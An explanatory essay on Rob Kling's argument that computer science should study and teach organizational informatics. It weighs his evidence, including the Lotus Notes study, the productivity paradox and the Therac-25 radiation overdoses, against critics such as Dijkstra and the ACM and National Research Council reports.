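# Rob Kling's call for organizational informatics in computer science education

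## Kling and the dispute over what computer science is, 1973–1992

Rob Kling (1944–2003) was an American computer scientist who started out in artificial intelligence and then spent three decades studying how organizations use computers. In 1992 and 1993 he argued that computer science departments should research and teach this subject themselves. He called it organizational informatics. It covers how people design, introduce and use computer systems in organizations, why such systems fail, and how they affect the people involved. He reasoned that many computer science graduates build systems for companies and public agencies, but few, in his view, had learned to analyze an organization.

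Kling's proposal became part of an older dispute about what computer science is. People who see the field as a combination of mathematics and engineering think that what happens in a city finance office belongs to another field. It is much harder to exclude if one thinks computer scientists should also be able to explain why some systems help their users and others hinder them.

### From artificial intelligence to city hall

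Kling took his doctorate at Stanford in 1971 under Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in artificial intelligence. His dissertation was on reasoning by analogy, in which a program uses a problem it has already solved to solve a new one. According to Thomas Haigh's obituary *Rob Kling* (2003), he taught computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for two years and moved in 1973 to the University of California, Irvine, where his interests turned to computers in society and public policy. That year he created a doctoral concentration in Computers, Organizations, Policy, and Society. He put it in Irvine's School of Information and Computer Science because he thought computer scientists should treat these questions as part of their own profession.

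Kling and Ken Kraemer, who directed Irvine's Public Policy Research Organization, helped set up a large study of computing in American city governments with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Kling's book *Computers and Politics* (1982) also dealt with high technology in local government. This kind of work made him suspicious of the usual explanation that organizations adopt computers because computers make them efficient. He thought that enthusiasts often pushed a system through because they associated it with progress, and that the results depended heavily on local circumstances.

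Kling criticized computers, but he also checked claims about their effects against evidence. In 1980 he published a long survey of empirical research on computing in organizations. According to AcaWiki's summary of the survey, *Social Analyses of Computing*, he examined the common claim that computers let managers watch their employees more closely. He found no strong evidence for it in settings such as police detective work or accounting, where workers had previously kept records by hand. He also suggested that a computer is better understood as a package than as a tool, because it includes the machine and the skills, departments and shared understandings that keep it running.

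Many people had written about the social side of computing before Kling. Haigh credits him with working for decades to persuade computer scientists that this was a field of study and not "a hobby for emeritus professors."

### What a computer science degree covered

In January 1989, a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, published the nearest thing to an official account of the discipline. *Computing as a Discipline* (Denning, Comer et al., 1989) defined computing as the "systematic study of algorithmic processes that describe and transform information." Its fundamental question was what people can automate, and automate efficiently. Kling later criticized a sentence in the paper's appendix: "Mathematics imparts analysis to the field; engineering imparts design."

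The task force described three ways of working. Theory involves defining objects, conjecturing how they are related and proving it. Abstraction follows the natural sciences and involves forming a hypothesis, building a model and running an experiment. Design follows engineering and involves turning requirements and specifications into a system, then testing it. The task force applied all three to nine subareas, none of which has organizations as its subject: algorithms and data structures, programming languages, machine architecture, numerical and symbolic computation, operating systems, software engineering, databases and information retrieval, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human-computer communication.

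Denning and colleagues admitted that a large number of computing graduates went into business data processing, for which most curricula did not try to prepare them. They called the question of whether computing departments or business departments should do so "an old controversy" and did not settle it. They may not have been able to, since their charter covered only an account of the field and an introductory course sequence. Still, they granted Kling's main factual premise three years before he made his proposal.

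### Usability versus computability

Kling answered the task force in August 1989, in a talk at an international computing congress in San Francisco. He kept revising the text, and in September 1992 he posted a 1991 draft to an internet discussion group during an argument over whether computer scientists are scientists.

In *Usability Versus Computability*, Kling (1992) distinguished two traditions within computer science. The computability tradition uses mathematics to study what computers can do and how efficiently. The usability tradition tries to understand and build systems that fit into human activity and support or change it, and it takes its theories mainly from the social sciences. He thought some research on new machine architectures or artificial intelligence belonged to neither tradition.

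Kling illustrated the point by comparing an Apple Macintosh SE, a modest desktop computer, with a Cray YMP, a supercomputer. The standard mathematical model of computation is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Under that model the Macintosh and the Cray do not differ significantly, because given enough time and memory, either can compute whatever the other can. Yet the Macintosh is far more usable for writing a memo or graphing 500 data points. The example is a little unfair to the mathematicians, who also study efficiency. But the Cray is the faster machine, so differences in speed don't explain why the Macintosh is better for writing a memo.

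Kling thought this a small example. In a larger one, a computer scientist advises an organization to put a powerful networked workstation on every desk rather than use a central computer with terminals, plus a few microcomputers for those who prefer them. Choosing between the two means deciding who gets access to which information, how much skill the staff will need, how much to spend on each worker and who controls the project. One can look for an optimal arrangement only if the people concerned have known and consistent goals, and in a project that involves several departments they often do not.

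Kling argued from this that mathematics may be all a computer scientist needs as long as he or she says nothing about the value of using computers. But most do discuss it, on committees and as consultants, and they are then making claims about people that a proof about algorithms cannot support. This is the strongest part of the paper, and a reader can accept it without accepting that computer science departments are the right place to study people. Kling did not argue in full for that further claim until 1993.

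The rest of the paper describes five perspectives on computing and society that Kling believed computer specialists held, ordered from the simplest view of society to the most complex. He warned that he had compiled the list informally, without systematically reading any literature or surveying anyone's beliefs, and asked readers to treat it as provisional.

The simplest perspective treats computing as mathematics and engineering with no deep social content. Kling found it in the ACM definition and thought it shaped most American curricula. He charged that the task force allowed only mathematical analysis, and that it recommended courses on human factors without acknowledging that their foundations lie in psychology. This is not quite fair, because Denning and colleagues list cognitive psychology among the theories of human-computer communication, and psychology, linguistics and philosophy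 as support for artificial intelligence. They do leave out any science of people in groups. They also complained that theory was not an integral part of most computing curricula, which were heavy on programming, so the ordinary degree of the 1980s was probably less mathematical than Kling made it sound, though it did not necessarily teach students any more about organizations.

A second group of specialists saw society as a customer for a series of better products. Kling's example was *Byte*, a popular microcomputer magazine that ran hundreds of notes and articles a year on new products and techniques. Its writers treated each product in isolation and did not examine how real offices get equipment of different makes and ages to work together.

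Kling next described the people he called computer revolutionaries, who believe that computers can and should reform schools, businesses and family life. They assume that more computing is better than less, that nobody loses by it, and that the main obstacle is perverse or undisciplined people. The writers he cited here include Feigenbaum, his doctoral supervisor. Kling thought they asked good questions but gave poor answers, because they looked at the equipment apart from the settings in which people use it.

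Kling had more sympathy for specialists who stress professional responsibility. They worry about threats to privacy and about unreliable software in aircraft, election counting and military command. They look for specific remedies, such as better software quality and rules for handling data. He valued their focus on solvable problems but wanted a wider analysis of the choices involved.

The last perspective, his own, is that computerization is a fundamentally social process. People who set a system's requirements and priorities are doing a kind of social design, much like planners of buildings and streets, because their choices open some possibilities for other people and close off others.

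Kling's caveat about the list matters because he gives no figures for how many computer scientists held any of these views. The list also runs from the simplest view to his own, so it is not a neutral survey. It is better evidence of what he thought was missing than of what his colleagues believed.

### Computing the Future

Kling soon had a more influential text to respond to. The National Research Council's *Computing the Future* (1992) was a report on the state and prospects of academic computer science and engineering in the United States. Its editors were Herbert Lin and Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the mathematical theory of computational complexity, so this call for a broader field did not come from people hostile to theory. (It did draw an attack from Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist.)

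*Looking to the Future of CS&E*, the second chapter of the National Academies' report, gave several reasons for broadening computer science and engineering (CS&E). Computing mostly serves other fields, and a person cannot design a programming language for composing music without knowing some music. Other fields will go on computerizing whether or not computer scientists take part, but will do it less well without them. Researchers who receive public money also have a duty to return something to the public. Finally, ideas from computing can be useful in other fields. For example, the mathematics of wiring a chip had helped to explain why cities are most congested at the center.

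There were also economic reasons to broaden computer science. The industry was moving from selling thousands of computers at a million dollars each to selling millions at a thousand dollars each, so it needed relatively fewer people to build the technology and more who knew what to do with it. For that work, a field such as accounting was often harder to learn and more relevant than a programming language. A broader discipline could also seek funding from new sources. In 1991, twelve federal agencies controlled more than $10 billion of research spending, and each put less than 1 percent of its research budget into computer science.

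The committee wrote that academic researchers had been "extraordinarily reluctant to engage the problems faced by business and commerce," although commercial users far outnumbered scientific ones. It said academics mocked the programming language Cobol as a relic, even though the vast majority of business programs were written in it, and had left business computing to business schools, library schools and departments of operations research and manufacturing.

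In North American business schools, the study of computing in firms was called information systems and had its own faculty, journals and degrees. The National Academies' *Computing Professionals* (1993) concludes that graduates of the various computing programs, including computer science and information systems, were not generally interchangeable in their preparation for work. In *Organizational Analysis in Computer Science*, Kling (1993) considered the field's place in business schools a mixed blessing because it brought researchers close to the study of organizations, but mostly businesses, leaving out hospitals, air traffic control, military operations and libraries.

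The National Academies' *Education in CS&E* reports what employers told the committee about computer science graduates. Several service companies had found that, after on-the-job training, graduates in other subjects, including music, often did as well as computer science majors or better, and had broader perspectives. Engineering firms often preferred to hire other kinds of engineers for computing jobs.

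The committee's response was cautious. It wanted undergraduates to learn more rigor and mathematics and gain some competence in an area where people apply computers. But it saw little room in a four-year degree, and recommended that industry look to the master's degree for professional training. It thought companies should teach knowledge specific to their own commercial settings in house. Its firmest recommendation was that doctoral students take a minor outside computer science, with economics and finance among the choices. In the National Academies' *Recommendations*, the closing chapter of the report's first part, the committee exempted students with a first degree in another science, engineering or mathematical field, but still predicted considerable resistance.

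Its priorities were to sustain the field's core, then to broaden the field, then to improve undergraduate teaching. It called for full federal funding of a high-performance computing program, at about $3.7 billion over four years, and another $100 million a year for research tied to applications and other disciplines.

Kling welcomed all this but thought the committee had missed what its own argument required. In *Computing for Our Future in a Social World*, a draft reply of December 1992, he pointed out that the report is full of examples of computer systems with great social value, and that each example depends on assumptions about how people will use the system (Kling, 1992). For instance, the committee had proposed better software for managing the models that executives use to forecast the results of their decisions. This assumes that people consult models in order to decide. In his 1993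 paper, Kling asked what happens if policy makers use them to justify decisions they have already made. The designers' intentions don't show which is happening, so someone has to observe how people use the models.

The committee noted that software for group work would need "careful attention to the social context," and it admitted that nobody properly understood the effects of running government computing on such a large scale. But none of its seven recommendations was for research into whether, or under what conditions, computer systems bring organizations the benefits promised in the report. Without such research, Kling wrote, computer scientists' claims about the value of their technologies resembled the lore of home remedies, partly valid and partly unfounded speculation. By his figures, the NSF was then spending about $100,000 a year on organizational informatics.

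## The 1993 argument for teaching organizational analysis

Kling wrote his reply to *Computing the Future* in stages. The PRIVACY Forum (1992), an email digest, carried a short position paper dated December 2. By December 17, Kling had a longer draft and expected a shorter version of it to appear in *Communications of the ACM* in February 1993. He had also softened his criticism of computer scientists who praised a technology without any skill in social analysis. In the first version he wrote that they ran "an exceptional risk" of offering self-serving opinion, but in the later draft he wrote only that they risked being misleading. The full paper, "Organizational Analysis in Computer Science," adds a survey of the research behind the proposal and describes a position he disagreed with but thought defensible.

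Kling's argument has four premises: mathematics cannot establish whether a system is usable; a system's value depends on the organization that uses it; many computer science graduates build systems for organizations; and few of these graduates have learned to analyze organizations. Even if all four are true, they show only that somebody should teach these students about organizations. To conclude that computer science departments should do it, Kling also needed to show that nobody else would do it properly, and he had the most trouble with this step.

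### From text editors to organizations

Kling had already illustrated the first premise with the Macintosh and the Cray, and in 1993 he added everyday examples. The same mathematical function can describe an editor that shows the page as it will print and the older arrangement, in which a writer edits line by line, types formatting commands and runs another program to see the result. Yet many people find the first much easier. Mathematics can help an airline store its reservations in less disk space, but it does little to show which services travel agents and passengers will find useful.

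Kling pointed out that computer science had already accepted human-computer interaction as a core subject, so its foundations had to include theories of human behavior. He went further and argued that a theory of usability also needs a theory of work and organizations, because people learn a system and maintain the data that accumulate in it alongside colleagues.

This last step is weaker. Psychologists can study one person using a computer in a laboratory, without looking at the organization where that person works, so Kling needed evidence that the organization itself makes a difference.

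### Federal forecasts and Lotus Notes

Kling called the view he opposed "systems rationalism." On this view, organizations are cooperative and have clear goals, people follow the rules and do their jobs as formally described, and computer systems are adequate to their tasks. He thought computer scientists had found rule-driven thinking powerful for things like compilers and had then applied it to offices.

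Kling's main counterexample was economic forecasting in Washington, which his colleagues Ken Kraemer and John King had studied with two others for a 1985 book, *Datawars*. Congress and the White House budget office exist partly to disagree with each other, and Kling said their economic models sometimes mattered most as a means of negotiation and persuasion. A systems rationalist would expect them to use the models to find the best policy. Kling suggested calling the models "persuasion support systems" instead of decision support systems. He gave the book's conclusion without describing any of its cases, so readers of his paper have to take it on trust.

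Kling did not claim that all modelling is like this, since people may use a model to explore options in one setting and to win an argument in another, perhaps with cooked data. He called this context dependence. The same system can have different uses and effects in different organizations, so an analyst must be careful about generalizing from one to the next. He was less careful himself when he suggested, without offering evidence, that the uses of global warming models might look much less scientific to someone who studied them in policy making.

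Lotus Notes, an early program for sharing messages and documents across a company, gives a better test of context dependence because the software stays the same. In *Learning from Notes*, Orlikowski (1992) studied the introduction of Notes in one office of a large consulting firm that she called Alpha. She conducted 91 interviews in that office and with the firm's headquarters and technical staff between February and June 1991, starting before the installation. She also observed meetings and training classes. Alpha's chief information officer had bought Notes for the whole firm so that consultants could pool their expertise. He wanted no pilot projects and thought if the technology was good enough, people would "drift into new ways of doing things."

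Alpha's consultants took readily to electronic mail, but they had not begun to share their expertise through Lotus Notes by the time Orlikowski's study ended. Some had learned of the purchase from the *Wall Street Journal*, and one wondered whether Notes was a new version of Lotus's spreadsheet. Classroom training lasted four hours at most and covered basic functions. Alpha judged its consultants by the hours they charged to clients, and they did not think they could charge a client for learning Notes. Consultants below the top rank competed for a few promotions each year, and some saw no sense in giving away the knowledge that made them stand out. Others worried that a stranger in another city would rely on something they had got wrong.

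Alpha's technical staff behaved differently. They had no billable hours and no "up or out" career ladder, and they used Notes to exchange technical expertise. Since both groups had the same program in the same firm, this is good evidence that its use depended on context. Orlikowski's *Evolving with Notes* also described a customer support department where the program succeeded and staff later changed how they divided work and shared knowledge.

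Still, *Learning from Notes* covers only the first months of use in one office, and Orlikowski warned that people's habits might change. The technical staff presumably also understood the software better than the consultants did. Poor understanding was half of her explanation for what went wrong, so comparing the two groups can't show how much the rewards mattered.

Kling (1996), in *Content and Pedagogy in Teaching About the Social Aspects of Computerization*, retold the Notes story for teachers. In his version, the main problem was that consultants expected to be penalized under the firm's reward system for time spent on the software. He mentioned that the chief information officer had overestimated how obvious its uses would be, but left out the limited training and the study's early date, which makes his account simpler than Orlikowski's. He also left out the technical staff, who were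 his best evidence.

In *Technologies-in-Practice*, Orlikowski (1999) took the idea further than Kling had. She argued that a program's features become rules and resources only when people use them, and that the same person may experience a technology differently at different times. If she is right, even knowing the organization well may not be enough to predict what people will do with a system.

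The other main study Kling cites on groupware, or software that supports groups, is Bullen and Bennett's *Groupware in Practice* (1990). By his account, they looked at 25 organizations whose systems combined electronic mail with databases, group calendars and tools for annotating text. People valued the mail almost everywhere but often didn't use the other features. Kling doesn't explain how Bullen and Bennett chose the organizations or measured use.

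The result fits poorly with context dependence, because if electronic mail succeeded in nearly all 25 organizations, its success can't have depended much on the organization. It does support a point about where designers should put their effort. A colleague of Kling's built a modelling system for managers at a telephone company and, as an afterthought, spent a few days adding a crude mail program. The managers used the mail regularly and often ignored the models.

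Kling cited Jonathan Grudin on why group calendars failed. Grudin argued that such systems often benefit people other than those who must do the extra work to support them. A group calendar helps the person who calls meetings, but everyone else has to keep their entries up to date. Group calendars have since become ordinary office software, so Kling's verdict that they were "often useless" applied to his own time. Their later success is consistent with Grudin's explanation, because sharing a calendar takes little extra work once people already keep one on a screen.

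### The printers in the department

Kling used "infrastructure" to mean the human and organizational resources, such as support staff, skills and time, that make a system workable. Kling (1993), in *Behind the Terminal*, imagined a university department where the faculty use IBM PCs with cheap dot-matrix printers, while the office staff use Apple computers and share two laser printers. The department then replaces two of the dot-matrix printers with laser printers, and its equipment list looks better. But if the new printers don't work properly with the faculty's software, the faculty have fewer printers to share and the office staff have more.

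Kling made the example up, so it can only show how an inventory might mislead. He also cited a survey by his own research group in which people reported better working lives where support for training and advice was best developed. The survey is closer to evidence, though good management may explain both the support and the better working lives.

### The productivity paradox

Kling's broadest evidence came from economics. The economist Robert Solow had remarked that computers appeared everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which others called the productivity paradox. *Computing the Future* had justified large public spending by the economic gains from computing, so Kling asked whether twenty years of investment had produced them. He reported that economists could not clearly say it had. He also cited Martin Baily and Robert Gordon, who found the statistics inexact, and very poor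 for banking, but did not think bad measurement was the main explanation for the paradox.

Kling claimed that many organizations got much less from computers than they could, even if computers paid off on average. He did not estimate how much less.

Later research on firms supports part of this. Drawing on case studies and statistical work, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) concluded in *Beyond Computation* that a firm's investments in its own organization have a large influence on what it gets from information technology, which is close to Kling's view. But they also concluded that computers had been raising productivity well before national statistics showed it, and that the statistics missed this partly because many of the benefits are hard to measure. This weakens the paradox as evidence for Kling, since some of the missing gains probably existed but went unmeasured.

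Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim, in *Strength in Numbers*, surveyed 179 large publicly traded firms. Those that based decisions on data and analysis had output and productivity 5 to 6 percent higher than expected from their other investments and use of information technology. The researchers used a statistical method meant to rule out the possibility that productive firms adopt the practice more often. So firms with similar technology can get different results depending on how their managers work, as Kling would have expected. Yet the practice linked to better results was using information to make decisions, which systems rationalists assumed managers did anyway. Apparently only some managers do, and whoever designs a system for them has to find out which.

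These studies are relevant to Kling's second premise, but they compare firms rather than the education of the people who built the firms' systems, so they don't show whether a university course would help.

### What graduates did and knew

Kling's premises about graduates have much less support. About 40,000 people a year were earning bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science in the United States. Kling wrote that "a substantial fraction" went on to build or maintain systems meant to improve organizations, but he didn't say how large that fraction was. The claim is plausible, and Denning's task force had said something similar.

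Kling also wrote that most of the 40,000 had no opportunity to study computing in organizations systematically, citing one article. In 1996 he reported that many North American departments offered courses on the social aspects of computing as electives, though few required them. A safer claim would have been that a student could easily graduate without taking one.

Kling's best illustration of the gap is cryptography. *Computing the Future* described a system in which two people can exchange messages securely if each keeps a key secret. In real organizations, people forget passwords, lose the cards that hold their keys, or share one key among a group whose members come and go. Kling thought professors tended to teach cryptography as applied mathematics and avoid these problems because they taught what they knew from their own education and research.

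He concluded from this that many graduates build systems that "underperform in organizational terms," recommend poor ways of introducing them, and are sometimes counterproductive. He had no data on this, and did not compare computer science graduates with business school graduates, or graduates who had taken a course like his with those who had not. He repeated the claim in 1996 in almost the same words, still without data.

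The number of computer science degrees fell from about 50,000 in 1986 to about 40,000 in 1989. Kling attributed a significant part of the drop to students who found the programs insular, but he cited no survey of students. The figures are also weak evidence of how students saw the subject when he was writing, because someone who took a bachelor's degree in 1989 had probably chosen their major around 1985.

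### Biology departments and medical schools

Kling described one alternative to his proposal as defensible. Molecular biologists play only a small part in training doctors, and they don't tell cardiologists how to practice. Computer science departments could likewise stay out of organizational matters. But then, he argued, they would have to stop talking about the uses and value of computer systems in any organization. Their research proposals could not mention applications. They would have to warn employers that their graduates might have no special skill in understanding organizational computing, and give up subjects such as software engineering, which deals with how teams work. He thought this position had "a distinctive integrity," though few departments were following it.

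On October 15, 1992, seven weeks before Kling's position paper, Dijkstra attacked *Computing the Future* and argued that applications do not belong in computing science. He had helped to shape the academic discipline in the Netherlands, where he and his colleagues decided that applications were not part of the subject. He thought a discipline needs coherence, meaning that its knowledge should improve its students' abilities and that using those abilities should improve their knowledge. Because computers can do almost anything, he argued, a department that includes their applications includes almost everything and loses that coherence. He also thought universities should not teach material likely to lose its relevance within about five years, and he regarded pleas for interdisciplinary science as symptoms of anti-intellectualism.

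Organizational informatics does badly on the first of these tests. Kling admitted that no single body of social theory covers computing and that the best researchers borrow from several social sciences. It does better on the second, because what students learned from Orlikowski's case in 1993 has lasted longer than most software. Few offices still run Lotus Notes, but many firms still judge staff by billable hours.

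Dijkstra also came close to accepting the condition that Kling set. He did not want a closer partnership with industry, and he suspected that the report stressed the experimental side of computing to extract money from politicians. Kling's objection therefore hardly applies to him. It applies much more strongly to departments that kept organizations out of the curriculum while asking for public money on the grounds that computing would help hospitals and businesses.

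Kling had to show that those departments could not rely instead on research about organizations done elsewhere in the university.

### Why not leave it to others?

Kling argued that computer science departments should teach organizational analysis themselves rather than leave it to other departments. Business schools and social science departments, he said, pursued their own questions and paid little attention to the technical details that matter to a designer. Sociologists, for example, saw computers as one technology among many, alongside drugs, power stations and television. Sociologists who specialized in computing ended up on the margins of their own field and had to write for colleagues whose concerns seemed irrelevant to computer scientists. None of these departments was set up to teach tens of thousands of computing students a year, either. Kling offered mathematics as a comparison.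 A mathematics department may be willing to teach graph theory to computing students, but the analysis of algorithms would be a much weaker field if only mathematicians worked on it.

The comparison works for research but less well for teaching, because the mathematicians in it teach the course. Kling answered that research and teaching go together, since professors teach what they study. That is a reason to hire some people who study organizations, but it does not rule out sharing the teaching.

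Some of Kling's evidence also weakens his argument. He conceded that the best North American research on the subject came from business schools and scattered social scientists. Orlikowski worked at MIT's school of management, and she presented the Alpha study at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work, where computer scientists could hear it. Her explanation depended on a technical distinction between software for groups and software for one person.

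Joint degrees would answer his complaint about technical detail if computer scientists helped to plan them. Kling accepted that computer science faculty could build good programs with social scientists or management schools on particular campuses. He objected only that this was no solution "on a national scale." But his own plan also had to start campus by campus, since by his account only a fraction of American departments had anyone who studied computing and human behavior. A joint program can borrow such people from elsewhere on campus instead of recruiting them, as a department acting alone must. However, it may not last if neither department depends on it, which is a real worry because these scholars are marginal in their own fields.

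Kling had first-hand experience of mixed research teams. *Behind the Terminal* describes the group he led from 1985 to 1991 to study how desktop computers change work. It had three to eight members, with research assistants from both computer science and social science, and it collected survey data from nearly 1,000 people. The computer science department supplied most of its computers, and a social science institute gave it an office and managed its grants. The two organizations had incompatible systems, which caused a good deal of extra work. Kling tells the story to explain infrastructure, and a leader's account of his own team is weak evidence. But it does show that he did his own research through the kind of cooperation he thought could not be relied on nationally.

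Kling's argument against leaving the teaching to other departments holds only in a narrower form than he gave it. Computer science departments need some people of their own who understand organizations, if only to know what to ask of other departments, but he did not show that they must do all the teaching themselves.

### What Kling asked for

Kling wanted courses at several levels. An elementary course would introduce the main findings and the limits of systems rationalism. More advanced courses would cover specific topics, such as how designers turn people's preferences into requirements, or how computer systems alter power and communication at work. He thought the courses needed many computing examples, because computing students usually would not see the point of sociological theory without them. He also wanted some courses to send students to observe computing in organizations.

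Kling did not say how many of these courses a degree should require or what they should replace. This is a serious omission, because *Computing the Future* had already reported that a four-year degree had little room for more courses.

Kling wanted to build research in organizational informatics the way other parts of computer science had been built, with national centers, grants to individual researchers, workshops, and short institutes to train newcomers. Computer science departments in Western Europe already had some projects of this kind, funded by the European Community. He estimated that the U.S. National Science Foundation was spending about $125,000 a year on organizational informatics, up from his December figure of $100,000. He named no target, but noted that programs to build a research field were all "multimillion dollar efforts." Kling was one of the few dozen researchers who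 stood to benefit from such funding.

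## System failures and professional responsibility in the curriculum, 1993–1996

Most of Kling's examples were systems that wasted money or that people ignored, but in his 1993 paper he also discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer made by the government-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died as a result. Kling used the case to argue that nobody can judge whether a computer system is safe by studying it only in a laboratory. In his 1996 paper on teaching, he discussed what computing professionals owe to the people their systems affect and how a course might prepare them to meet those obligations.

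### The Therac-25 accidents

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and government records. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist, had taught in Kling's department at Irvine. Clark Turner was a lawyer and her doctoral student.

The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumors with a beam of electrons, or convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper ones. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent safety circuits and mechanical locks. AECL did not duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. According to Leveson and Turner, one programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from an older machine and apparently leaving very little documentation. When AECL analyzed the machine's safety in 1983, it assumed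 that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis.

The first overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia. A woman felt intense heat during treatment and accused the technician of burning her, but the technician said that was impossible. The clinic's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. When the physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fail to spread its electron beam, the engineers said it could not.

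Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the Therac-25 stopped five times during one treatment, and each time the display showed that it had given no dose. The operator kept pressing the key to proceed, which was normal practice because the machine often stopped and no patient had come to harm. Leveson and Turner report that AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. The company changed the design and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. AECL wrote to the hospital that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries.

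The next two accidents were in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54," which the manual did not explain, and the display showed that the dose was too low. She pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt a shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom broken. He died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, found nothing and suggested an electrical problem, so the hospital eventually put it back into service. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator saw the same message, and a second patient died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce the message at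 will.

Leveson and Turner found that fast typing could trigger the fault, so a practiced operator was more likely to cause an overdose than a slow one. After an operator entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she changed the type of beam and returned to the bottom of the screen within that time, one part of the program moved the turntable to suit the new beam, while another kept the settings for the old one. As far as they could tell, the program never checked whether the turntable position matched the beam settings.

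The Therac-20 had the same software error. A physicist at the University of Chicago found that the error made his machine blow fuses whenever a new class of students began using it and edited the settings in unusual ways. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. This is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison, and it suggests that such circuits would have prevented the Tyler deaths, whatever else was wrong at AECL or in the hospitals.

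After the accidents at Tyler, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key operators used for editing and to disable the switch under it with tape. In January 1987, before AECL had installed a larger set of repairs, a different software error caused an accident at Yakima. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The following month, American and Canadian regulators had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL then added hardware safeguards, including a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner thought it had been a serious mistake to assume that fixing a particular error would prevent future accidents.

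### Jacky's explanation and Leveson and Turner's

Kling compared Leveson and Turner's investigation with an earlier one by Jonathan Jacky, who had worked from published reports. According to Kling, Jacky partly blamed pressure to treat patients quickly and a screen that did not make important error messages stand out. Leveson and Turner gave less weight to working conditions and stressed that news of the problems did not reach regulators and other hospitals. Jacky therefore discussed licensing developers of such systems and regulating computerized medical equipment, while Leveson and Turner wanted better training for software engineers and better communication between manufacturers and customers.

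Their disagreement was milder than this suggests. Leveson and Turner wrote that more accidents of this kind would make certification of software engineers "inevitable," and suggested that governments might require manufacturers to give users a record of accidents and repairs. They worried that strict standards could hold back progress, and that some companies would do no more for safety than the standards required. But they thought somebody had to represent the public against a company's desire for profit.

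Kling concluded from both accounts that computer scientists have to study safety in the organizations where people use a system. The facts support him, because a laboratory test of the Therac-25 would not have included a broken intercom or an operator who had learned to ignore error messages. It also would not have revealed that AECL told Tyler's physicist it knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated the Hamilton injury the summer before.

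But many of Leveson and Turner's lessons are about engineering. They advised manufacturers to keep hardware locks when adding computer control, to document software, and to design machines so that no single error can be catastrophic. Students could learn all this in a course on software safety without studying organizations. The case also isn't evidence of what was missing from the programmer's education, because neither the lawyers nor Leveson and Turner could find out anything about that education.

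Leveson and Turner's investigation better supports Kling's claim that other departments would not do this research for computer scientists. They had to trace both the timing of a program and the path of a complaint through a company, and few sociologists or business professors would have been able or willing to analyze the program's timing.

### Air traffic control and lost keys

Kling also cited a study of British air traffic control by John Hughes, David Randall and Dan Shapiro. The Mediator computer system that controllers used had no backup and failed regularly during the study, yet nobody had attributed any civil collision in British airspace to a failure of air traffic control. The researchers concluded that its reliability came from the people and equipment together. Kling later added that an organization's practices can protect people from unreliable technology, but can also put them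 at risk when the technology improves. A designer who replaces a faulty system without understanding how controllers have learned to work around it may make flying more dangerous.

Kling did not describe what the controllers did, and mid-air collisions are so rare that a clean record is limited evidence of safety. The Therac-25's operators had also adapted to an unreliable machine, by pressing the key to proceed. The habits people form around a faulty system may therefore keep the fault from causing harm or hide it, and finding out which requires watching them work.

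Kling complained that professors taught cryptography without key management. Sound mathematics does not make a system secure if people lose or share their keys. Leveson and Turner took the same view of safety, which they called a quality of the system in which people use the software, not of the software itself.

### Responsibility in routine work

In 1996, Kling distinguished between courses that emphasize ethics and those that emphasize social analysis. He wrote that teachers who emphasize ethics reason much like people who want physicists to think about the ethics of designing nuclear weapons. They encourage students to see themselves as influencing the fates of thousands or even billions of people. Kling described his own reasons as "much more mundane." He thought computing professionals needed social analysis to do their routine work properly.

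Kling also thought the need for organizational informatics was growing. Until the early 1970s, most computer specialists worked in separate organizations, away from the people who used their machines. As smaller computers spread, more specialists worked close to users and could make other people's jobs better or worse.

Kling took his example from a phone call he received while writing the paper, in which a newspaper reporter asked what he thought of a company that used software to remove games from its workers' computers. One could answer that the company owns the computers and does not pay people to play games, or that it has no more right to search a computer than to search an employee's desk for playing cards. Kling thought the question needed a more thorough analysis. He would ask whether the managers preferred to control their workers or to build their commitment, how employees could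 normally use the company's resources for personal purposes, and how the company dealt with people who took work home or worked unpaid overtime.

The answers could change what a sensible manager does. If the staff often work unpaid in the evenings, for example, deleting their games may lose the company more in goodwill than it gains in working time. However, Kling gave no verdict, and he did not say what the person told to install the software should do if the managers refuse to discuss it. His analysis also does not settle whether searching the employees' computers would be wrong even if the software made everyone more productive.

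Kling wanted technical people to ask about right and wrong. He quoted Paul Goodman, an American social critic, who wrote in 1969 that "technology is a branch of moral philosophy, not of science." Goodman reasoned that technology is supposed to serve the common good, so technicians should be able to criticize the plans they are told to carry out. He thought they should also know some social science, law, medicine and fine arts. Kling contrasted this with the traditional view that technologists should improve the means and leave the ends to others. One or two courses of the kind Kling proposed would have given students only a small part of the education Goodman wanted.

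Kling agreed less with Ian Reinecke, whose book *Electronic Illusions* (1984) was much harsher about technical experts. Reinecke thought that the people who know most about technology are often the worst at seeing what it does to ordinary lives, and that their colleagues dismiss critics as unstable. Kling rejected this as a judgment on the whole profession and thought it applied best to technologists who were deliberately indifferent to social questions. But he saw little evidence that computer science had been comfortable for people who raised deep questions. Professional societies had groups on computers and society, which he called "marginal oases," but their members got little support from their employers.

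### Whose interests?

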